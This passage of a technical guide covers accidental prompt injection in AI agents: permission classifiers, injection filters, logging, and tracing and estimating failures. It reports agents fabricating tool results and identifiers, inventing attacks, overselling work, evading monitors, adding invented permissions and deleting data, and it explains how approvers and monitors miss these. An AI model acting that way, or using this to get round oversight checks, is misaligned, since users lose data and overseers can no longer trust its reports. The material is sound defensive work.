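| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
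| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 overeager actions are the most relevant to accidents, because no attacker was involved. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the 17% figure is rough. It represents about nine actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

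In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Hiding the agent's prose from the classifier can't prevent this mistake, because the classifier is misreading the user's words. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, to lift a block, a user must now name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch. The approval normally covers one action.

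Human approval has weaknesses too, because a person can approve an action without reading it. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful.

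### When the approver can't tell where a value came from

Hiding tool results prevents the classifier from checking where an agent got an identifier. If an agent asks to cancel job abc123, which the user never mentioned, it may have found that identifier in a list of jobs or invented it, as with the made-up repository number at Vercel. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hiding the results gives better protection from prompt injection.

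In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to someone else. But an approver that blocked every action using an identifier the user hadn't typed would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

The harness can give the approver the missing facts without the surrounding text:

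```
{"action": "cancel_job", "job_id": "abc123",
 "found_in": "list_jobs, call 7",
 "owner_is_requesting_user": true}
```

Ordinary code fills in the last two fields from the execution log and the job scheduler. If the agent invented the identifier, `found_in` is empty, and the harness can reject the call without calling a model. If the agent picked a colleague's job, the ownership field is false.

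Claude Code now does something similar in a few cases. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it runs `git status` itself and tells the classifier whether there is any. Developers can also attach a note to a tool's result in a field named `classifierContext`. They should include only facts that code has checked, because copying text from the result would let an attacker's words reach the classifier.

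The classifier blocks some commands because a value is missing. For example, if an agent tries to run `rm -rf "$VAR"` and the classifier can't see where the variable got its value, the classifier blocks the command until the agent writes out the full path or the user names that path.

Information about the environment seems to help the classifier catch attacks. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more of this information, such as whether a repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The agent's explanations had made the classifier worse, so the source of the extra information appears to matter more than the amount.

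The classifier also reads the standing instructions in CLAUDE.md. If the agent can edit that file, it could add a permission it invented, which the classifier could later treat as the project's policy. A person should approve changes to any file the classifier reads. Compaction can drop limits that the user states only in conversation, so code should enforce the important ones, such as a ban on pushing to a certain branch.

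### Authority gained through delegation

When an agent delegates part of a job to a subagent, the agent's instruction becomes the user message in the subagent's conversation. An approver given only this conversation cannot distinguish that message from one written by a person.

In the support system, the false cleanup rule reached the cleanup agent as the task "Delete all old files on the export server." That agent's approver would see the task as an explicit request from the user, so even an approver with perfect judgment would allow the deletion.

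Auto mode therefore runs the classifier before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the delegated task with what the person asked for. If the support worker asked only to clear the stuck exports for account 4812, a task that covers every old file on the server clearly goes too far. The classifier can refuse the delegation before the subagent does anything.

This check can catch only problems that are visible in the task description. A task described as "Finish the cleanup" might pass, and the subagent could then find the false rule in its saved notes. A stronger design would also send the worker's original message to the subagent's approver, marked as the only human request, and label the delegated task as model output. The approver could then compare every deletion with what the worker asked for.

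Auto mode also reviews the subagent's work and report when the subagent finishes. If the classifier finds a problem, the parent agent still receives the report, with a warning at the top. The warning can keep the parent from relying on a bad result, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion.

### False alarms from injection filters

A filter can also mistake harmless text for an attack. Injection filters look for instructions aimed at the model, and some of a system's own text fits that description. A reminder such as "No human has replied, so do not treat this notice as approval" is a command to the model in the middle of other data. If a filter removes it, the agent loses a safeguard. A plan or task description from another agent can look just as suspicious.

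No published study appears to have measured how often filters flag a system's own reminders. The closest measurements cover harmless tool outputs. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran the correct tool calls for two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker and no language model involved. Every alarm on the results was therefore false. Liu tested 15 detectors, including these:

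| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks affected | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

A task counts as affected if the detector flags any of its outputs. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool result whose only text was "Password updated."

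Tests on ordinary prose wouldn't have predicted these rates, since ProtectAI v2 flagged just 1.2% of business emails. Labelling the source of the text can greatly reduce a detector's false alarms. When Liu labelled τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", the Sheltron detector's false alarm rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

False-alarm rates also vary widely in other studies. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports no false alarms on AgentDojo for a filter that cleans tool outputs. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a rate of 5.7% on harmless retrieved text, mostly from material that describes commands, such as technical documentation.

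The closest figure for ordinary agent behaviour is much higher. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a detector flagged 41.2% of harmless sessions across 13 models. The agents had recalled something from memory and emailed it to their team. Leaking a memory to an outsider takes the same sequence of operations and differs only in the recipient, which the detector didn't check.

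If 0.4% of actions are falsely blocked and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 reviewed actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block. Auto mode limits the damage from false blocks by returning the reason for each block and letting the agent look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. Auto mode's separate filter for tool results adds a warning to suspicious text instead of deleting it.

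The simplest way to exempt a system's own reminders from filtering is to filter outside text first and have the harness add the reminders afterwards. The exemption should depend on which program added the text, never on the wording, which a model could copy.

### Choosing what a reviewer should see

1. Write the reviewer's question in one sentence and name the evidence that would answer it. If code can check that evidence, use code. A database query can count the stuck exports for account 4812 without a grading model.
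2. List every text the reviewer could receive and who could have written it. Remove anything the agent under review wrote, unless that text is the work itself.
3. Add the person's original request, from the harness's own record, and the exact action. Pass both along at every delegation.
4. If the reviewer needs a fact from the text you removed, have the harness look it up and supply it as a separate field. If the lookup fails, mark the fact as unknown and send any irreversible action to a person.
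5. If the reviewer has to read the agent's text, use code to reject empty or cut-off text first. When the task is to compare an answer with a reference, leave out the question if the comparison doesn't need it.
6. Test the reviewer on real harmless work and on known failures. Include an empty report, a confident report of a failed job, an invented identifier and the system's own reminders. Add or remove one input at a time, and count wrongful passes and wrongful blocks separately.
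7. Repeat the tests whenever either model changes.

In the support system, these steps would lead to the following inputs:

| Reviewer | What it should see | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Grading model | The worker's request, which calls succeeded, and the number of stuck exports before and after | The planner's closing report |
| Approver for deletions | The worker's request, the exact call and the owner of each file | The planner's reasons and saved notes |
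| Approver for delegated tasks | The worker's request, the full task and the subagent's permissions | The planner's explanation of why the task is needed |
| Injection filter | Outside text, labelled with its source | Reminders that the harness adds itself |

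## Detecting an accidental injection and tracing its source

Some accidental injections will get past every check, and the first sign may be a customer asking where a file went. Explaining the loss then depends on what the system logged before it happened.

### What to log

| Record | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|
| Token IDs of each prompt and each reply, before parsing | Tell a model fault from a parser fault |
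| The exact input to each receiver, after any truncation | See what the receiver actually read |
| The person, program or model that produced each message, with an ID | Follow a text back to its origin |
| Versions of the model, harness, chat template and parser, and the sampling settings | Rebuild the same system for a replay |
| Every tool run, with its arguments, status and full result | Check claims about what happened |
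| Every approval given through the interface | Check claims about permission |

Saved text can't replace the token IDs. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* points out that a parser may have repaired a tool call before the text is saved. Different tokens can also produce the same word, so retokenizing the text may give a different sequence. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM returns the IDs for both prompt and reply if the request sets `return_token_ids` to true. If a hosted model doesn't return token IDs, the harness should save each request and response before changing either.

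Standard tracing tools may omit the most useful records. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording messages, system instructions and tool definitions optional, partly because they often contain personal data. A team that accepts the defaults may know how many tokens a model read but not what they were. It's better to record the text and restrict who can read it. The standard has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which helps when a harness switches models partway through a session, as in the one that erased 700 GB.

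Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much the inputs help in tracing a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and asked models to find the step responsible for each failure. With full records, the best method that only read the logs found the right step 30% of the time, compared with 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. A small program between the agents and the model copied every request and response, so the researchers didn't have to modify the agents.

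Investigators also need to know where all the logs are. When Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models, its first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those of subagents. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged.

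### Signals and their false alarms

| Signal | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|
| A role marker in the assistant's text | The agent is writing a test file for a chatbot |
| An approval with no matching interface event | The owner approved this kind of action in advance |
| A tool name outside the registry | Someone renamed the tool after the run |
| An identifier absent from every earlier input | The agent has just created it, as with a new file name |
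| A result with no execution record | The model's provider ran the tool and kept the record |

The harness should stop an irreversible action when its approval or tool name has no matching record, since a delay usually does little harm. A role marker in ordinary text only needs to be logged and checked to make sure the harness didn't store it as a user's message. Cursor's leaked tags caused trouble because they were stored that way.

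A burst of commands such as `echo test123` is a weaker signal. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* describes it as a sign that the model doubts whether the shell is working. The shell may in fact be broken, but results that the agent reports soon afterwards are worth checking.

### Detecting invented results and identifiers

The first detector compares an agent's report with the execution log. It works best if each claim in the report cites the tool call behind it:

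```
for each claim in the report:
    call = execution_log.find(claim.call_id)
    if call does not exist:                 flag "no such call"
    else if call did not finish:            flag "no result yet"
    else if claim.field not in call.result: flag "no such value"
    else if claim.value differs from the
            value in call.result:           flag "wrong value"
```

The third test is necessary because a completed call may return nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines this case, where the call is correct and reaches the tool, but the model reports a value the tool never returned. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a similar detector in which the harness signs a receipt for every tool call. The receipt includes facts from the result, such as counts and prices, and any later change to the receipt invalidates the signature.

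Free-text reports are harder to check because the checker has to decide whether a sentence claims a result or only states a plan. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) flags a run when the log contains no tool output but the final answer claims an action or result from a tool, excluding refusals and statements of intent. If a model makes this judgment, it should compare the answer with a record. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two model judges agreed only moderately when they classified an agent's behaviour (a kappa of 0.58), but closely when they compared its answers with the correct ones (0.91).

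The second detector looks for identifiers that the model invented:

```
for each identifier in the tool call:
    first = earliest occurrence in the full log
    if a model wrote first:   flag "possibly invented"
```

The detector has to search the full log for a value's real source, because compaction may have removed that source from the current context. It also has to find the value's earliest occurrence, because a tool can return the model's own text. For example, if the planner invents a job number and searches for it, an error message such as "job 7731 not found" puts the number into a tool result. The detector misses a wrong account number that appeared in an earlier list of accounts, because that number has a real source.

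### Tracing a deletion backwards

Suppose the cleanup agent in the support system has deleted every customer's old export files, as in the example of a guess that became an order. The investigator starts from the deletion and reads each component's exact input:

1. **The command.** In run 402, the cleanup agent ran a deletion on the whole exports folder. Its raw tokens contain the same command, so the parser didn't alter it.
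2. **The task.** The cleanup agent had received the instruction "Delete all old files on the export server." The log gives the planner as its source, and no user message contains anything similar.
3. **The memory.** The worker had asked the planner only to clear stuck exports for account 5077. The planner's input also contained a saved note, "Old export files are leftovers and can be deleted", which the memory writer had produced after run 318.
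4. **The summary.** The memory writer had received a summary of run 318 that called account 4812's March files leftovers. It didn't mention permission to delete anything.
5. **The reasoning.** The summarizer had received the planner's original remark that the files were "probably" leftovers and that it hadn't checked.

The search ends at the first component that produced a faulty output from a sound input, which here is the summarizer. The memory writer then made a separate, more dangerous error by adding a permission, so correcting the summary alone might not have prevented the deletion.

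In a long run, it may not be obvious what triggered an action. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) scores how strongly each earlier step, and then each sentence, influenced an action. In one of its cases, an instruction that an attacker had planted in an email scored highest. Such scores can suggest which text to test first.

### Replaying the run without the suspect text

The trace shows that the false note reached the planner, but not that it caused the deletion, since the planner might have ordered a cleanup anyway. A replay like the ones Chu ran on summaries can test this:

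1. Restore the system to the moment before the planner read its memory, in an isolated copy where the deletion tool only records requests.
2. Run the planner ten times from there with nothing changed.
3. Replace the note with a harmless sentence of similar length and run the planner ten more times.
4. Compare how often it orders the cleanup:

effect = share of harmful runs with the text − share of harmful runs without it

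If the planner ordered the cleanup in eight of the first ten runs and one of the second ten, the difference of 70 percentage points would be strong evidence that the note triggered the order. If it never ordered the cleanup in either set, the replay hasn't reproduced the fault and can't identify the cause. The investigator can test the summary in the same way, by restoring the word "probably" and checking whether the memory writer still adds a permission.

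The unchanged runs matter because agents often behave differently on a second attempt. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restarted failed runs from a random step without correcting anything, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A single successful run after removing a text is therefore weak evidence that the text caused the failure.

The restored system may also differ from the original in hidden ways. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a fixed program in place of a model and a tool that sometimes failed at random. Their snapshots looked identical to the original states, but the restored runs differed from the live run in 9 of 24 states when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when it failed 20% of the time. The snapshots didn't include the position in the random number sequence,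 and adding it made all 24 match. Five restored copies had matched each other every time, so comparing only the copies would have missed the fault. An investigator should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original log before altering anything. Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model, in which case the investigator can compare only rates over many runs.

The replay should be judged on the next relevant action, because runs soon diverge. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one action from a web agent's options. At the next step, the altered and original runs chose the same action only 28% of the time. In the cleanup case, the action to compare is the task that the planner writes for the cleanup agent.

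If the faulty text has already led to file changes, the investigator should restart from a point before those changes. Otherwise the agent gets a corrected history but files that still contain the damage.

The same method works on other kinds of text. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results and replays the run from that step. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of the model's replies and replays the user's later messages as recorded, although a real user might have responded to the new reply differently.

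### How well models find the responsible step

Reading long traces takes time, so teams may want a model to do it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested this in January 2026 on 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, of which 443 contained a hallucination that led to a wrong answer. Human annotators marked the responsible step and sorted the hallucinations into five categories with 14 subcategories. The best of 13 models given the whole run at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step 41.1% of the time, while random guessing found it 8.7% of the time. Accuracy depended heavily on the category:

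| Category | Example | Responsible step found, average of five proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A wrong calculation | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | False information from the user | 47.9% |
| Retrieval | A summary that misrepresents its source | 34.6% |
| Planning | An invented fact in the plan | 26.9% |
| Tool use | A wrong argument or a missing call | 11.6% |

Tool use is the category closest to accidental injection, and the models did little better on it than random guessing, which scored 7.2%. Longer runs were also harder, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. Showing it the run one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens. The test was harder than everyday work in one respect, because Liu and colleagues left out runs on which four model judges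 all agreed.

Other benchmarks give a similar picture. The earliest here, by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, is called Who&When and covers systems with several agents. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, recently ran newer models on it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5:

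| Test | Right agent or component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in May 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026, full logs and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, October 2026, short runs (9 steps on average) | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Who&When, October 2026, long runs (29 steps on average) | 57–82% | 25–39% |

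The ranges cover five proprietary models. The percentages for the long runs imply a test set of only 28 runs, so a single run changes a score by almost four points. Who&When also records only the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues examined its 184 failures and found that at least 21% didn't contain enough information for a developer to identify the cause reliably.

The correct answer depends partly on how blame is defined. Liu and colleagues blame the first error that led to the wrong result, while Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if its job was to catch that error and it didn't. In the cleanup case, the summarizer is at fault under the first rule, but an approver would be at fault under the second if it had let the delegated task through. In AgentHallu, human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step in 77.9% of cases.

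Canale and Soulis avoided such labels by testing whether a diagnosis worked. A model read a failed run and replaced one action, and the original agent continued from there. They measured how much this raised the agent's success rate compared with replaying its original action at the same step. On 62 failed runs averaging 66 steps, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step was at fault but ranked eighth at repairing the runs, so agreement between models doesn't show that a diagnosis is right.

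When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose every failure a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of cases. The runs in this test were already known to have failed, information a live monitor doesn't have. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate of failing runs by 45.2 points when it read them afterwards, but by 30.6 points when it had to intervene during the run.

Automated tracing is useful for choosing which steps to inspect first, but not for determining the cause. Current models miss the responsible step about half the time on short runs and more often on long ones, and tool faults are among the hardest to locate. An investigator can ask the model for several candidate steps, check each against the log, and replay the most likely one.

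### Telling an accident from an attack

The investigator should find the earliest occurrence of the harmful instruction in the full log. If it came from an email, web page or file, an outsider may have planted it, but it could also be harmless text that the model misread, as in the gerbil example in Willison's documentation. The investigator should then find out who wrote it and whether it was aimed at an agent.

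If the instruction first appears in the model's output, an accident is more likely, but an attack is still possible. The model may have paraphrased an attacker's text, decoded it, or loaded it from a memory saved weeks earlier. A search for the exact words would miss all three.

Replaying a step can also help trace the source. *AgentSentry* (2026) repeats the step under four conditions, pairing either the user's request or a fixed substitute with either the original tool result or a cleaned one. No tool takes real effect during the replay. If the agent still proposes the harmful action without the user's request, but stops when the tool result is cleaned, the outside text probably caused it. If the agent still proposes the action when all outside text is cleaned, the cause is more likely in the model's own text, its memory or the system prompt.

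This test shows what drove the action but not whether anyone intended it. *AttriGuard* (2026) assumes that the user's instruction is the main cause of a legitimate tool call, and that outside text is the main cause in an attack. A tool call triggered by a stray sample command in a manual would therefore look like an attack. *AgentTracer* (2026) warns that legitimate operations can influence the harmful action and so be wrongly suspected of causing it.

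Until the source is known, the team should assume an attack. A false alarm means losing some hours and replacing some keys, but if the team wrongly assumes an accident, an attacker may keep a working key or leave instructions in memory for the next run. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that attacks on current agents still succeed.

The first steps are to pause the agent, copy the logs before a restart or compaction erases any of them, revoke every key the agent could read, and block writes to shared memory. The team can relax these measures once a complete log shows that the instruction first appeared in the model's output, and replays show that the model can produce it without outside text.

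### When the agent reports the attack

Sometimes the only evidence of an attack is the agent's own report. The invented attack in therealjhuber's session, described earlier, was a repeat. On May 30, 2026, Claude made and withdrew the same accusation twice in 16 minutes:

- **02:37:** Claude wrote in a draft pull request that an injected instruction had appeared while it was reading a document. It added that it had checked the file and found it clean.
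- **02:39:** It searched for text resembling an injection, found none and withdrew the claim.
- **02:51:** It reported the attack again, this time in the output of a code audit, and quoted a command that the attacker had supposedly wanted it to run.
- **02:53:** It withdrew the claim again, after the user's question and a search of both audit files.

Both searches gave the same result, and the search of the audit files settled the matter because the text was supposed to be in them and wasn't. Neither a detailed accusation nor a confession from Claude could settle it, since its statements contradicted each other and its first false report even included a claim of verification. It's still safer for a person to run such a search, or to read its result in the execution log, because an agent that invents attacks can also invent search results. About eight minutes after the second retraction, Claude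 noticed that it had invented the output of another command in a handoff document that was supposed to contain no hallucinations.

A model may also be a poor judge of its own text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented the same wrong claim either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from another source. An investigator who wants a model's opinion is therefore better off asking a fresh model that doesn't see the text as its own.

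A search for the text can mislead if it ignores the order of events. madewithlove's *my email agent invented a prompt injection then fell for it* describes an agent that read incoming mail and sent its owner summaries. One day it reported a prompt injection, but the inbox contained no such email. The only recent message confirmed a conference registration. The log showed what had happened:

1. The agent looked for its mail script in the wrong folder. When the command failed, it made more than 25 calls in about 90 seconds, many of them only to test whether the shell worked.
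2. It eventually fetched the email. The response was about 52 KB, so the harness saved it to a file and gave the model a 2 KB preview.
3. The preview stated that the body had a size of zero, which is normal for an email in several parts. The real content came later in the file, and the model never opened it.
4. The next step was to decode the email from base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. The model had nothing to decode, so it encoded a message of its own and ran that through the decoder.
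5. The decoder returned an email containing a prompt injection, which the agent reported as an attack.

A search of the tool results would have found the injection and seemed to confirm the attack. The detector for invented results would have found a completed call with matching output. Only the order of events reveals the mistake, because the encoded text first appeared in the model's own command. The detector for invented identifiers would catch this if it also checked long arguments.

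The owner could trace the text to its source but couldn't tell why the model had invented an attack rather than an ordinary email, because the log hadn't saved the model's reasoning.

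## Estimating how often it happens

No one appears to have published a rate of accidental injection in real use. The closest figures are for related faults, or are counts of companies and news reports instead of calls and sessions, so a team that needs a rate for its own system has to measure it.

The closest study is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce. A model judge read about 8,600 real coding sessions, looking for overselling, where an agent claims more than it has done or checked, and monitor evasion, where it weakens a review of its own work without permission. In SWE-chat, a public dataset, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion. The rates in Transluce's own sessions were only 0.1% and 0.0%, so the result evidently depends a great deal on whose sessions the judge reads.

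One of the severe cases came close to accidental injection. A planning agent was supposed to ask the user a series of questions and save the answers in a file that later agents would treat as final. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice each time and committed the file, but the user noticed in time to undo the change. If another agent had built something from that file, the case would have passed the three-part test.

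The true rate of accidental injection could be higher or lower than 1.8%. That figure includes false claims that only a person read, and it leaves out malformed commands, which are neither overselling nor monitor evasion. The judge also didn't count honest mistakes, such as misreading a test log, as severe.

Surveys of companies are even harder to use, because the share of companies affected depends on how many agent sessions each one ran. Mascellino (2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. A risk of about 1% per session would produce that 65% if every company had run 100 sessions, but a risk of 1 in 95,000 would be enough if every company had run 100,000.

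### Four quantities that people confuse

A rate can refer to any of these:

1. **Faulty outputs per call:** model outputs that are malformed, or that would have an unwanted effect if the receiver acted on them.
2. **Faulty outputs that pass the checks.**
3. **Unintended actions:** cases in which a receiver did something nobody asked for.
4. **Harm:** what those actions cost, such as lost files or leaked keys.

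The tool-call error rates given earlier measure the first quantity. The contamination rates for shared memory are closer to the third, but they were measured under conditions that made contamination likely.

These invented figures compare two versions of the support system over 100,000 calls each. Version A has an error-prone model and strict checks, and it deletes files permanently. Version B has a better model and a parser that repairs broken calls, and it keeps deleted files for 30 days.

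| Quantity | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 2,000 | 100 |
| Faulty outputs that passed every check | 20 | 60 |
| Unintended actions | 15 | 45 |
| Customers who permanently lost data | 4 | 0 |

Version B took three times as many unintended actions as version A, although it looks twenty times safer on faulty outputs. But only version A's customers lost data.

Real agents show a similar gap between measures. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives coding agents harmless tasks and checks whether they succeed and whether they cause unintended damage. Leading agents completed about 95% of the tasks, but only 37.0% of runs were both successful and safe. The tasks were curated, so these results aren't an estimate of how often ordinary work causes damage.

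### Cyera's 188 incidents

Cyera, a data security company, counts 188 incidents in which AI systems harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, describe how they arrived at this number:

1. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD, safety research, the security press and online discussions.
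2. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and group them.
3. Their team reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, including the 188 without an attacker.

Halamish and Tokarev's totals don't quite match. They describe the 188 cases in one place as direct harm without an attacker and in another as cases that involved corporate production environments. Their three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218. Some incidents may belong to two categories, but the post doesn't explain the difference.

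It also doesn't list the 188 cases, so nobody can apply the three-part test to all of them. These are eight of its examples:

| Example | Would it pass the three-part test? |
|---|---|
| An agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company | Only if the agent meant to delete something else, such as a test database |
| An agent moved most of a user's cryptocurrency when asked to close one position | Only if the agent had planned a smaller transfer |
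| An agent deleted much of a Windows drive while unattended | Unclear without the command and the plan |
| An agent invented reports of completed subtasks | Only if another component acted on the reports |
| Agents ran up $47,000 bills in endless loops | Only if a component mistook model output for a new request |
| An Amazon agent deleted and recreated part of a live system | No, because the agent chose to do this |
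| A Sears support system exposed customer records | No, because the fault was in access to a database or API |
| A trading agent lost 62% of its capital | No, unless a trade differed from what the agent intended |

None of the eight clearly passes. The 188 cases may include many accidental injections, but the published descriptions don't support an estimate.

Selection bias makes the count even less useful for estimating frequency. An incident enters the collection only if someone notices the damage, blames the agent and publishes an account. Suppose people publish accounts of one in ten deletions but only one in a thousand "silent integrity failures". Cyera's 65 deletions would then represent 650 in total, and its 23 silent integrity failures would represent 23,000. Halamish and Tokarev themselves believe that leaks and poor access controls are badly underreported.

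The collection also doesn't include the total number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a rate from it. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If companies ran ten times as many sessions, incidents could rise tenfold without any change in the risk per session.

### Other incident collections

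The public issue pages of coding tools provide a better-documented count. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues from the GitHub repositories of 13 AI systems. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures. The two additional annotators agreed closely with the lead author in trials, with kappas of 0.93 and 1.00. Al Hasan and Biswas also published the annotated incidents, so an auditor can check each one.

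The 547 failures are 3.3% of the issues collected, not 3.3% of sessions. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of them high or critical in severity, perhaps partly because people are more likely to report serious damage. They labeled 134 cases as destructive operations and 100 as bypassed authorization, and one case can have several labels. Neither label distinguishes a malformed command from a bad decision, and public reports often omit the user's exact prompt.

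The collection includes only one case of an invented software package, but the study by Spracklen and colleagues described earlier found over 205,000 distinct invented package names in generated code. Faulty outputs can be common even when incident reports are rare, because most attempts to install a nonexistent package fail.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs a public catalogue of 44 entries called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It covers agents that deliberately acted against the user's intentions, so it excludes purely accidental deletions. Eighteen entries come from METR's own evaluations, where staff chose the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, and companies that publish more detail will have more entries. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

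Even counts of the same kind of damage vary widely. Adversa AI, another security company, lists nine cases of coding agents destroying data between June 2025 and July 2026, while Cyera counted 65 deletions over a longer period.

### From a fault rate to a session risk

Suppose every call has the same probability *p* of a fault, and the calls are independent. The chance of at least one fault in *n* calls is:

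P(at least one fault) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a fault rate of 0.1% and 500 calls, this is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Other rates and session lengths give these risks:

| Fault rate per call | 50 calls | 500 calls | 2,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.002% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

A test without any faults doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no faults in *N* calls is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

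*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), or roughly 3/*N*

For 3,000 calls, the limit is about 0.1%. A team could therefore run 3,000 calls without a fault and still have a system in which 39% of long sessions go wrong.

To show that the risk in a 500-call session is below 1%, the team needs a much lower fault rate:

1. Setting 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.01 gives *p* ≈ 0.002%.
2. Finding the number of faultless calls that would rule out a higher rate gives *N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 149,000.

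This is about 50 times as many calls as in the first test.

It's better to count sessions directly, because this doesn't require the calls within a session to be independent. By the same formula, 299 faultless sessions show with 95% confidence that the session risk is below 1%. At 500 calls per session, that takes about the same number of calls. The team should fix the number of sessions in advance. A plan that allows one faulty session needs 473 sessions, and one that allows two needs 628.

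### Why calls are not independent

Faults cluster, so calls in the same session often resemble each other. Suppose 0.1% of all calls are faulty, but every fault occurs in the 1% of sessions where 10% of calls are faulty. About 1% of 500-call sessions would then contain a fault, compared with 39% if faults occurred independently, but each affected session would contain about 50. A test of 3,000 calls spread over six sessions would have a 94% chance of finding no faults.

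The model version is one cause of clustering. Some Claude Code users stopped seeing invented tool results when they switched back from Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7. If a test combines results from both versions, the average may not be accurate for either one.

The rate also depends on context length. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and the stray channel markers in gpt-oss often appeared only after ten or more turns. Testing thousands of short conversations is therefore a poor way to estimate how often failures occur a hundred turns into a long one.

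The prompt can matter even more. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own probability *p*ᵢ of producing an unwanted behaviour. The risk across *n* queries is then:

P(at least one fault) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

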